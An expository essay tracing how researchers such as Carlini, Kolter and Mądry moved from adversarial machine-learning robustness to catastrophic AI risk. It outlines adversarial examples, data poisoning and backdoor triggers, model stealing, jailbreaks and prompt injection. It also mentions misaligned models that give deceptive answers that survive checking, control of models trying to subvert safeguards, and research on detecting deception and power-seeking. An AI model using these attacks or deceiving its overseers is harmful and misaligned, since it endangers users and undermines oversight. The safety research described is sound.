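# How researchers move between machine learning robustness and catastrophic AI risk

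## The two research agendas and their shared vocabulary

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. A machine learning model gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. Attackers can tamper with the training data, craft inputs that make the model fail, or query it until its answers reveal private information. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand such attacks.

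The robustness agenda is research on attacks and defences for existing models, with a stated attacker and a measurable goal. The catastrophic-risk agenda is research meant to prevent mass-casualty, civilisation-scale or extinction-level harm from advanced AI. Much of it concerns systems more capable than any that existed when the work began. Some of the best-known robustness researchers now spend part or all of their time on catastrophic risk; Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, puts his own share at about half. Other people worried about catastrophe first and took up robustness later. These moves raise three questions: who moved and why, which knowledge and methods carried over, and what researchers lost by moving.

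### Origins in computer security

The field's first targets were spam filters. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates its founding work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few edits could get a spam message past a filter. The filters were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and added the weights up. A spammer could misspell the words most indicative of spam and add some typical of legitimate email, while keeping the message readable. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues set out a general scheme that separated attacks during training from attacks on a finished model.

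In 2013, two groups with different aims published work on altering inputs to change a neural network's output. Biggio's group wanted to evade malware detectors, and did so by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the model's output fastest. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were trying to understand what image classifiers had learned, with no attacker in mind. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected objects or backgrounds to change visibly. The changes were almost invisible, and the group named the altered pictures "adversarial examples".

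Much more work followed. Fast methods for generating adversarial examples appeared in 2014, model stealing and membership inference against commercial services in 2016, and backdoored neural networks and stronger training methods in 2017. By then, Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures in two years. They also complained that newcomers kept rediscovering things security researchers had known for years, such as how to build a substitute model, attack it, and transfer the attack to the real target. The field had already been through one migration in which many people arrived before they had learned the existing research.

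### Four families of attack

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters (the numbers learned in training). A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Each of the four main families of attack has its own threat model.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model produce a wrong output, often through a change people cannot see. The attack succeeds if the model gets the input wrong but a person would still see it as what it was before. For example, Szegedy and colleagues altered a set of photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier then labelled every altered version "ostrich".

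Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. A spammer might feed a filter messages that teach it to block legitimate mail. A backdoor is a stealthier result, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a road-sign classifier that read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign had a particular sticker on it. Their attacker is a company that trains models for customers, or anyone who offers a trained model for download. The attack succeeds only if the trigger works and the model also passes the customer's accuracy checks. With triggers as plain as a yellow Post-it note, accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%.

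Membership inference is an attack on privacy. An attacker who has a record and can query a model tries to work out whether that record was in the model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with one disease, a correct "yes" reveals a diagnosis. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) relied on models often responding differently to their training data than to other data. They trained imitation models on data they knew, recorded how the outputs differed for members and non-members, and trained another model to detect the difference. On models of shoppers' purchases that they had trained through commercial services, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's.

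Model stealing is copying a model's parameters or abilities by querying it. The attacker is typically a paying user who wants to stop paying, or who wants a private copy on which to rehearse other attacks. The attack succeeds if the copy agrees with the original on nearly all inputs. Some simple models can be copied with basic algebra. For example, a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of *d* inputs into a probability, has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries give enough equations to solve for them. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used 650 queries to copy a digit-recognition model that they had set up themselves on Amazon's service, which took 70 seconds. In weight theft, by contrast, the thief takes the files that hold the parameters, usually by breaking into a computer or by bribing or impersonating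 someone with access.

### The adversarial-example problem

The best-studied of these problems fits on one line:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here *x* is the original input, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and *y* is its correct label. The symbol *θ* stands for the model's parameters, which the attacker cannot change. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The attacker chooses *δ*, the change to the input. The largest change to any single value is ‖*δ*‖<sub>∞</sub>, and *ε* is the limit on it. The attacker looks for the change that increases the loss the most without moving any value by more than *ε*.

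For images, the standard limit is 8/255. A digital image usually stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The attacker may change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128, and a black pixel stays nearly black.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why such small changes matter, starting with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are *n* values and the weights have average size *m*, an attacker can shift the total by *εmn* by raising each value by *ε* where its weight is positive and lowering it by *ε* where its weight is negative. The shift grows with the number of values, even though each value changes by only *ε*, and even a 32 by 32 pixel color image has 3,072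 values. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Their method computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel one small step in whichever direction raises the loss.

Random noise does not have this effect, because its individual changes mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. These results show the difference between average performance and worst-case robustness, which means correct behaviour on the most damaging input the threat model allows.

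The main practical defence is adversarial training: generate attacks against the model while it trains, and train it to answer those correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest,

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y) \Big]$$

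in which the inner part is the attacker's problem from before, 𝔼 is the average over inputs and their labels, and the developer picks the parameters that keep the average worst-case loss low. To solve the inner part they took many small gradient steps instead of one, and pulled the result back inside the limit after each. On CIFAR-10, a collection of thumbnail photographs in ten classes, their defended network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, against 95.2% for a network with ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack at the 8/255 limit its accuracy fell to 45.8%. The defence was a large advance, and it still cost some everyday accuracy and failed on more than half of the attacked images.

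Adversarial training also gives no guarantee, because it finds attacks by searching, and a better search may find worse ones. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within the stated limit succeeds. Where no proof exists, the meaningful test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Biggio and Roli recount an example from 2013, when Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the files past it. They took this as a sign of surprising robustness, but they had in effect designed the attack for linear models, and their detector was non-linear. When they later tried a gradient attack suited to non-linear models, it worked.

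After a decade of such work, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still called the small-perturbation problem "largely unsolved", while also describing it as a "toy" problem. Theoretical papers on it continue to appear, including *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). A model that fails the test is certainly not robust, but one that passes may still be insecure, because real attackers have no reason to respect a limit of 8/255. The limit gave researchers a way to compare defences, which they find much harder to do with language models.

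### Misuse and misalignment

Researchers in the catastrophic-risk agenda begin with a harm that has not happened and work back to what could prevent it, whereas robustness researchers can usually run the attack they are studying the same day. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), covers incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Shah and colleagues accept what they call an evidence dilemma, in which society cannot wait to observe such harms and so has to prepare before the evidence is clear.

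Shah and colleagues sort the dangers by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse it is the user, who deliberately gets a capable model to help cause harm. The standard example is a person with no training in biology who wants a model's help to make a pandemic virus. In misalignment it is the AI system itself. A misaligned model consistently acts towards ends its developers did not intend, for instance by giving confident answers that survive human checking although the model has the information to tell that they are wrong. Carlini compares this with a chess program, which has no desires but will make moves that further a win from any position. (Honest mistakes, and harms that arise from many parties interacting, are two further categories that Shah and colleagues leave aside.)

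Misuse fits the robustness researcher's habits well because it involves a human attacker with a goal, some knowledge and some means of access. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the attacker looks for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. Developers may also try unlearning, which means removing particular data or knowledge from a trained model. They must also guard against weight theft, because a thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Shah and colleagues propose that the people testing these safeguards should have full knowledge of them. Robustness researchers call this kind of test an adaptive attack.

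Misalignment fits less well because nobody needs to tamper with an input or the training data, and the model being tested is also the suspected adversary. Some security thinking still applies. Shah and colleagues would treat a possibly misaligned model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. But researchers have no agreed counterpart to the 8/255 limit, which would define a small set of permitted moves to search for the worst case. Evidence that robustness research helps against misuse is therefore weak evidence that it helps against misalignment.

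Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many techniques for aligning models plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that faithfully serves human goals can serve terrible ones. They list robustness among the ways to reduce this risk.

Shared terms can hide the difference between the two agendas. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists "misuse violations" and "misaligned outputs" alongside poisoning and membership inference. Because it is a catalogue of attacks, its misaligned outputs are caused by an attacker, whereas in the catastrophic-risk literature a model can be misaligned without one.

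### "Near-term" and "speculative"

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that problems such as adversarial robustness turn up at every time horizon. They concluded that it may be too simple to divide the two agendas by time, as people often do, with robustness as the near-term problem and catastrophe as the long-term or speculative one. Their search ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints and the online forums where much of the debate about extinction takes place, so the overlap they found is mainly within peer-reviewed work.

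Which risks count as "near-term" or "speculative" also depends on what models can do at the time, since the first label is a forecast and the second is a judgement about evidence. Shah and colleagues plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, partly because they find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030. They defer the novel risks of superintelligence as more speculative. A different forecast would change which risks they address now and which they defer. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of a report by an international group of experts, uses the single term "emerging risks" for both harms that are already visible and harms that remain uncertain but could be severe.

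A speculative harm can become real within a few years. Carlini warned in earlier research that malware could use a language model to read every file on a victim's computer and write a tailored blackmail letter. By November 2025 he reported that real malware had begun to do this, and he no longer considered the risk speculative. A researcher who says "I moved to speculative risks" may therefore be describing work that seemed speculative at the time but no longer does.

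## What researchers say about why they moved

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, has given the fullest public account of a move from robustness towards catastrophic risk. In essays from March and November 2025, he explained why he had changed employer, why he had started to worry about AI and how he now divides his time. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who worked on certified defences and now chairs a safety committee at OpenAI, has described a similar change of view in interviews. Both men came to take large-scale harm more seriously as the models improved, but they still work mostly on threats from human attackers rather than on misalignment.

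### Progress in the models

In 2019 OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss GPT-2, a language model it had just built. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, recalls going as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 hurt nobody, so he was right, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons. The model was harmless because it was incompetent, and the people urging caution were thinking about its successors.

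Carlini wrote the essay as the argument that would have convinced him in 2019, and much of it is about cost. A criminal may have to spend hours or days researching a victim to write a convincing fraudulent email, so the method pays only against valuable targets. A language model could do the same work in minutes or hours for a tiny fraction of the price, and Carlini thought the models of early 2025 were nearly good enough. He thought mass surveillance would need slightly better models and mass unemployment considerably better ones. Human extinction would need more capable models still, and he described it as a worry for people who expect models to outperform humans at almost everything. He thought it less likely than the nearer harms. By March 2025 he feared large-scale misuse but did not accept that AI would probably kill everyone.

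Carlini was describing his 2019 views from six years later, and people can remember a change of mind as neater than it was. Some of the record is older than the essay, though. In August 2024 the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog that Carlini had spent at least a few hours a week with language models over the past year and estimated that he wrote code at least 50% faster. The next month Willison quoted Carlini's warning to alignment researchers that their problem was harder than adversarial examples. In March 2025 Carlini wrote that he would not be surprised if models outperformed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, but that he would not be surprised by merely ordinary progress either. These entries make it credible that his experience with the models came before the change in his research, but they don't show how much it contributed.

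In November 2025 Carlini also cited rising test scores. The best models' accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, had gone from 55% to 92% in about a year. On CyberGym, a collection by Dawn Song's group at Berkeley of about a thousand programs with known security flaws, the score had risen from about 13% to 66%. The 66% figure comes from giving a model thirty attempts, which Carlini defended because an attacker can easily tell which attempt worked. He was wary of GPQA, since a good test question for a person may be a poor one for a model, but he took the trend seriously.

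The same essay recommends writing down in advance what evidence would change your mind, to guard against hindsight. For example, he says he might support the open release of models as long as they cannot easily help someone produce something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. If a model ever could, he would already have committed to a response.

### Freedom to publish

Carlini left Google DeepMind in March 2025, after seven years at Google, citing difficulty getting papers published. He had joined Google Brain, a research group that Google later merged into DeepMind, because he thought it was by far the best place to do open research. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, until he could no longer do the work he thought most important. He said he had kept publishing only because he was willing to force papers through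 "regardless of what the rules say".

He praised his colleagues and immediate managers, and attributed his disagreement with DeepMind's leadership to two of his beliefs. He thinks research on security flaws in machine learning should be public by default, because the field has too much left to learn for any organisation to manage alone. He also thinks a scientific paper should state its results plainly, and not read like a press release or a legal document. The second belief suggests that the company cared about how papers were worded as well as which ones were published, but he kept the specifics private. A company might reasonably hold back an attack that still works on its products. Readers have only his side of the story, and without the specifics they cannot tell how often DeepMind delayed papers for reasons like that and how often for worse ones.

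Anthropic appealed to him partly because its policy seemed to match his own. As he understood it, the company keeps its methods for training the best models secret but treats safety research as something to share, since everyone needs safe models and nobody yet knows how to make them. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to staff there, from the founders to junior researchers. He admitted that he had received some special treatment and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. His case is therefore weak evidence about how freely an ordinary employee of either company can publish.

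The dispute over publishing explains his change of employer better than his change of subject. In his March statement, he said he would continue his research on adversarial machine learning at Anthropic. He also doubted that full artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can, would arrive within two or three years. He put wide error bars on that forecast and promised to rethink his plans if it looked wrong a year later.

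### Influence and fit of skills

Instead of joining Anthropic, Carlini could have started a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders and much of the logistics in place, or looked for a university post. The most important of the three reasons he gave for his choice was influence. A researcher at a company that trains frontier models, the most capable models of their day, can help shape a model before its release, while an outsider usually studies it afterwards. He gave these reasons in March 2025, before he had started the job, so he was predicting how useful he would be there.

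His second reason was that he is better at doing technical work than at supervising it, and he thought a university or nonprofit would need him to supervise more. The third was that he could easily reverse the decision. He could leave Anthropic after two months without causing problems for anyone else, but he would have felt bound to give a nonprofit or a university two or three years. He committed to one year but had stayed longer by late April 2026, when Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026) presented him as an Anthropic researcher.

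Carlini's skills also limit which risks he is willing to study. In the November essay he argued that researchers are not interchangeable, and that nobody could assign him an arbitrary problem and expect work of the same quality. He takes the threat to jobs seriously but will not write papers about it, because he does not know how to think about economics.

He also gave a moral reason, which is that he does not want people to remember his research the way they remember the work of scientists who tried to improve cigarettes in the 1950s. He was speaking at a conference of language-model researchers, where by his rough count about 80% of the papers aimed to make models better and between 10% and 20% had anything to do with safety. He wanted to persuade some of the researchers in the larger group to switch, and describing his own change of mind would help him do that. This aim may have influenced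 which parts of the story he chose to tell, but it is no reason to think he invented the change.

### What Carlini moved to

Two or three years before the November essay, Carlini was spending almost all his time on adversarial examples, data poisoning, membership inference and model stealing. By the time he wrote it, he was spending about half his time on risks that he "previously would have classified as science fiction". He still worked on the older problems and considered them important, but he admitted that he knew nobody who worried about his standard example, a cat photograph altered so that a classifier labels it guacamole.

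Carlini's main new project is measuring how well language models can automate finding security flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. An attacker who wanted a new flaw used to have to hire an expensive expert or run a simple program that looks for easy bugs. Carlini saw models becoming an option between these two. In most of his earlier research, the model was the target of the attack rather than the attacker.

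The other project is about jailbreaks that would let someone use a language model to help make a bioweapon, if models ever became capable of that. Carlini had heard that a specialist in biology could probably make a dangerous virus already. Society relies on people with the necessary training having also learned why they should not. A capable model would give the skill to anyone who asked, whether or not they had learned that restraint. He was reluctant to think about software this way, since he would never restrict access to a hammer or a debugger, and language models still felt like tools to him. But he would not rule out ever classing them with weapons. The jailbreak work is much closer to his old research than the exploitation work is, because it again involves a person looking for an input that makes a model fail.

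He wrote "I don't know how to do research effectively in this area" about misalignment and the possibility that AI kills everyone. He mostly disagrees with the recent book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. But he objects to people who dismiss the argument because it sounds like science fiction, and he encouraged anyone who sees how to study the problem scientifically to try.

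His entries at MATS, a programme in which experienced researchers mentor newcomers to AI safety, complicate this a little. MATS's *Anthropic* page lists four topics for him: the control and monitoring of AI, evaluations of what models can do and tend to do, the security of AI systems, and adversarial robustness. He is the only one of the eleven mentors on the page without "misalignment science" among his topics, which fits what he wrote. But control is related to misalignment, because it aims to prevent a catastrophe even if a badly misaligned model is trying to subvert the safeguards. A separate profile, MATS's *Nicholas Carlini*, also lists scheming, deception and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result. However, its biography still places him at Google DeepMind, so at least part of the profile is out of date.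 A list of topics offered to students is also weaker evidence than his own description of his work.

In 2026 his public work was mostly about what models can do. Willison records that in February Carlini had a team of Anthropic's Claude models build a C compiler. By April he was giving interviews about models that find and exploit flaws in widely used software, a capability he had predicted five months earlier. In June, after a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Axios reported that he was one of three Anthropic employees due to meet the Commerce Department. Jailbreaks had been one of his research topics three years earlier.

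### Kolter's route

Zico Kolter also began with classifiers. In an early profile, BCAI's *Zico Kolter*, he described his research as building systems that people can trust, including image classifiers that are provably robust to certain classes of attack. Carnegie Mellon University credits him with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness. In 2023 his team turned to language models and showed that an automated search could find ways past their safeguards. Much of his earlier subject remained in a later talk, *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, which covered robustness to jailbreaks, training that builds in safety from the start, and ways to stop others from distilling a model by training a copy on its outputs. Preventing distillation is closely related to defending against model stealing.

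When Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that his work was mainly about "AI safety, alignment, and the robustness of machine learning classifiers". His earlier profile does not use the terms "AI safety" or "alignment". Both his research and the vocabulary for describing it had changed since then, so some of what looks like a move between fields may be continuing work under a new name.

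His stated aim in joining the board was to influence OpenAI's work. Carnegie Mellon University quoted him as looking forward to helping guide that work with his knowledge of safety and robustness. Unlike Carlini, he kept his university post. He told Bloomberg that part of his value to the board was his deep involvement in current research, according to ExpertFile, a directory of experts.

Kolter chairs the four-member Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. According to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, the committee can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe. Kolter described the power more modestly, as the ability to request delays until the company has taken certain precautions. He would not say whether the committee had ever used it. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of their agreements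 to let OpenAI reorganise its business. He gained the right to attend every board meeting of the for-profit company as a non-member. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has criticised OpenAI, thought that some of the commitments could matter a great deal if the board took them seriously, but otherwise might have no practical effect.

In a university interview that Carnegie Mellon University summarises, Kolter divides the risks of AI into four categories:

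- immediate security threats, such as an attacker tricking an AI system into leaking data
- effects on society, including jobs, the economy and mental health
- catastrophic harm by malicious people who use AI to increase their abilities
- superintelligent systems that nobody can control

Robustness researchers already study the first category, and the last two belong to the catastrophic-risk agenda. The second doesn't fit neatly into either agenda, but it is part of his job at OpenAI. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," he told O'Brien, then mentioned agents that leak data, the security of model weights, bioweapons, cyberattacks and people's mental health.

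Zico Kolter was more specific about his own work when he spoke to an audience of AI safety researchers. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, from his time on OpenAI's board, he described three stages of concern, which he expects to arrive in order. In the first, outsiders manipulate the AI systems that other people use, for example through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. In the second, users themselves turn capable models to harmful ends, such as making bioweapons. In the third, people lose control of the AI itself. He argued against tackling these one at a time because the later dangers are much larger. But he admitted that he works far more on the first two and that losing control had seemed "very hypothetical" to him for a long time, adding, "Maybe I'm late to the game."

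He also said he had once considered other people's research on the subject speculative, but no longer did. He was most confident about solutions to manipulation, less confident about misuse, and least confident about loss of control. He saw real progress in making models resist manipulation, though nobody had solved prompt injection. He thought companies had become better at assessing the dangers of misuse than at choosing precautions, because the biological knowledge that can be misused also helps people develop vaccines. He thought nobody could yet measure whether a given piece of research reduced the risk of loss of control. He expected progress on the first two problems to help with the third, but not to solve it.

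Kolter may have been more willing to call himself a latecomer when speaking to people who had worried about loss of control for years, just as he had reason to stress everyday harms when speaking to a news agency. But the two accounts are compatible, and admitting that he does little research on loss of control did not make him look good to people worried about it. He has also said that very few people, even among those working deeply in machine learning, anticipated the recent explosion of capabilities and risks.

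### Money and employers' interests

Carlini did not list pay among his three reasons for joining Anthropic, but in November he warned readers that he would benefit personally if language models succeeded. He wrote that he would not work at Anthropic if he thought the models were definitely bad for society, and that he currently believed he would quit if the harms came to outweigh the benefits. He asked readers to keep both points in mind.

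Such an interest could bias Carlini's testimony in two ways. An employee might play down the harm the company's products do. Carlini's essay shows little sign of this, since it discusses at length the harms he thinks language models already cause, from higher electricity bills to a teenager's suicide. An employee might also exaggerate how powerful the products will become, because a model that could be dangerous also sounds valuable. Carlini's frankness about present harms does not make this second bias less likely. The best check on it is evidence from outside the company, such as the CyberGym scores.

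Even when an account is sincere, it also matters when it was written and whether an employer saw it before publication. Carlini wrote *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* in the week between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic, so neither company employed him at the time, although he had already chosen to join Anthropic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar move from the funder Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he was speaking only for himself but had shared the post with both organisations' communications staff before publishing it.

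Kolter has a commercial interest in AI security. He and Matt Fredrikson, a colleague at Carnegie Mellon, are among the founders of Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for weaknesses and sells defences. In *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a 2026 Latent Space interview, Fredrikson said the company grew out of more than a decade of their research on attacks against deep learning systems. Gray Swan had recently raised money from investors. Its customers include frontier laboratories, and it tested how well Anthropic's Mythos model resisted prompt injection. Kolter said in the interview that demand for specialist AI security companies would only grow. He had studied such attacks for years before he could sell protection against them, so money doesn't explain well why he became interested. It may help explain why he has stayed with manipulation and misuse, where companies will pay for tests and defences,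 and done less on loss of control.

### People who stayed

After Carlini's 2025 keynote at CRYPTO, a cryptography conference, a cryptographer asked him why he was trying to recruit cryptographers. The man said they had not created the problem, and added, "I just want to work on my nicely scoped math proofs". Carlini admitted he had no great counterargument, but he thought language-model researchers did not have that excuse, because they had created the problem.

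The cryptographer was making two objections. The one about responsibility does not help a researcher who builds the models. The other is about what makes a problem worth a career, and robustness researchers could make it too, since an attack with a fixed limit and a measurable success rate is also nicely scoped. Carlini leaves misalignment to others for a similar reason. He too prefers problems he knows how to work on, though he and the cryptographer differ on which problems to leave to others.

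Carlini's essay doesn't name the cryptographer, and his side of the conversation is available only in Carlini's retelling. Researchers who consider a move and decide against it rarely write about it. Carlini called it a huge privilege to be able to leave a good job over a disagreement about research when many people in technology were struggling to find work. A junior researcher with the same complaint would risk more by making it public. Published accounts therefore probably overrepresent people who moved, especially senior ones.

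For some researchers, the public record shows a change of subject but not the reasons for it. Dawn Song of Berkeley has worked for years on attacks against machine learning, and her group built CyberGym. In spring 2026 SPAR, another programme that matches newcomers with mentors, advertised a project led by Song and Yiyou Sun on detecting deception and power-seeking from a model's internal signals, so that a system could halt the model before it acted. This is research on misalignment, which Carlini says he does not know how to study. The advertisement describes the project's method and goal but not Song's reasons for pursuing them.

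## Careers, grants and joint projects

Most people who write about changing fields have done so themselves. One way to avoid this selection bias is to choose a group by something its members did years ago, then find out where each of them went. In February 2019 nine researchers published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples. Four worked at Google Brain, three at MIT and two at the University of Tübingen. They included Carlini, the first author, and Aleksander Mądry, whose group had developed the standard form of adversarial training.

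### The nine authors of a 2019 guide

Anish Athalye left robustness but did not move into catastrophic risk. He published a step-by-step guide to making adversarial examples in July 2017. A year later he, Carlini and David Wagner of Berkeley showed that most of the defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, did not work. According to Carlini's website, the defences only made existing attack algorithms fail, and stronger attacks succeeded. Athalye later co-founded Cleanlab, which audits the labels in training data, according to the company's page *The Team*. In January 2026 Handshake, a data-labelling start-up, bought Cleanlab, and its three founders joined Handshake's research organisation, according to a TechCrunch report carried by the jobs site Simplify. Athalye still wrote about attacks in 2021, when he described inverting PhotoDNA, a system that fingerprints images,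 but the projects he lists are mostly tools for programmers and for handling data.

Nicolas Papernot took on a safety role without changing his research subject. He is a professor at the University of Toronto and, according to CIFAR's *Nicolas Papernot*, co-directs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that made him a fellow in 2023, lists his interests in its profile *Nicolas Papernot* as the security and privacy of machine learning, the same as in 2019. His laboratory, CleverHans, shares its name with a library of attacks that he and Ian Goodfellow helped to write. As co-director, he can still influence which safety projects other people pursue, so the appointment may matter more than his own research topics suggest.

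Carlini has also moved partway into catastrophic AI risk, and spends about half his time on risks he once thought of as science fiction. Mądry moved furthest, though indirectly.

| Author | Employer in 2019 | Latest work established | Moved to catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | OpenAI, which he rejoined in October 2026 | Yes, with interruptions |
| Nicholas Carlini | Google Brain | Anthropic, on AI-driven hacking and jailbreaks | Partly |
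| Nicolas Papernot | Google Brain | University of Toronto and Canada's AI safety research programme | Partly |
| Anish Athalye | MIT | Handshake, after its purchase of Cleanlab | No |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google Brain | Google DeepMind, on simulating fusion reactors (2024) | No |
| Dimitris Tsipras | MIT | OpenAI (2024) | Unclear |
| Alexey Kurakin | Google Brain | Not established | Unclear |
| Wieland Brendel | University of Tübingen | Not established | Unclear |
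| Jonas Rauber | University of Tübingen | Not established | Unclear |

The evidence for Goodfellow and Tsipras is older and more limited than for the first four. Goodfellow is an author of a 2024 paper on TORAX, a program that simulates the plasma in a fusion reactor. Tsipras is one of many authors listed in OpenAI's December 2024 system card, a safety report for its o1 model. The list shows that he worked at OpenAI but doesn't describe his work there.

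Of the nine, one moved, two moved partly, two did not move and four are unclear. Between three and seven therefore moved at least in part. Even with a complete count, the nine would be an illustration rather than a representative sample, because they came from three institutions, knew each other's work and were already well known when they wrote the guide.

The two who did not move into catastrophic AI risk were Athalye, who went into business, and Goodfellow, who went into physics. Researchers who tired of small-perturbation attacks therefore had options other than working on catastrophic risk.

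### Aleksander Mądry

Mądry received his doctorate from MIT in 2011. He spent a year at Microsoft Research and then, according to Mądry, taught at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne until early 2015, before returning to MIT. His group's 2017 work on adversarial training made him one of the best-known people in robustness. When MIT News profiled him soon after he got tenure, he already wanted models that people could understand and use "safely" and reliably. That goal applies to ordinary products as much as to dangerous ones.

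In March 2023 Aleksander Mądry testified at a hearing in the US House of Representatives. His witness biography, *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT* (2023), described his research as an attempt to understand machine learning "from a robustness and deployability perspective" and listed him as director of MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning. Later that year he took leave from MIT, joined OpenAI and became head of its new Preparedness team.

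The team's job was to track, evaluate and forecast catastrophic risks from frontier models and to help protect against them, according to *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, a CNBC story carried by NBC Connecticut. This resembled Madry's old work in some ways, since robustness researchers look for the input on which a model does worst and evaluators of catastrophic risk look for the worst thing a person could do with the model. But at MIT he could define the attacker's limits in one line of mathematics, and nobody had a comparable definition of what a would-be bioterrorist could do.

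OpenAI also gave Mądry some formal influence through its Safety and Security Committee, which it announced in May 2024 to advise the board. He was one of its original members, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Zico Kolter, who had also made his name in robustness, became the committee's chair soon afterward.

In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to a job focused on AI reasoning. Accounts differ on what the move meant. The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, which broke the story, presented it as a removal, as did CNBC's unnamed sources. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Mądry was working on a "very important research project". According to Kaur and Biswas in *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*, the company said he would have a bigger role in its research organisation,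 while two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, took over Preparedness to unify its safety work.

Both could be true, since a company can promote a researcher and weaken his old team with the same decision. One anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role who was "empowered at all". CNBC noted that the decision came less than a week before a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman. The letter therefore could not have caused the decision, although OpenAI could have known that it was coming.

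None of these accounts includes Mądry's own explanation. He did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether he asked for the new job, accepted it willingly or had no choice. His years on reasoning may have been a return to research he preferred, so they are poor evidence that he had stopped worrying about catastrophe.

Mądry resigned from OpenAI in May 2026, according to the Argentine newspaper La Nación's *“Prioridad central”: un exjefe de Seguridad de OpenAI vuelve a la compañía* (2026). AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a short summary of a report in The Verge, says he planned to start a venture on the economic effects of AI. It dates his move to reasoning work to "last summer", a year too late, so it is a weaker source for details than La Nación. On 23 October, La Nación reported that he was returning to OpenAI to work with Jakub Pachocki, its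 chief scientist, and connected his return with growing concern about the progress of AI.

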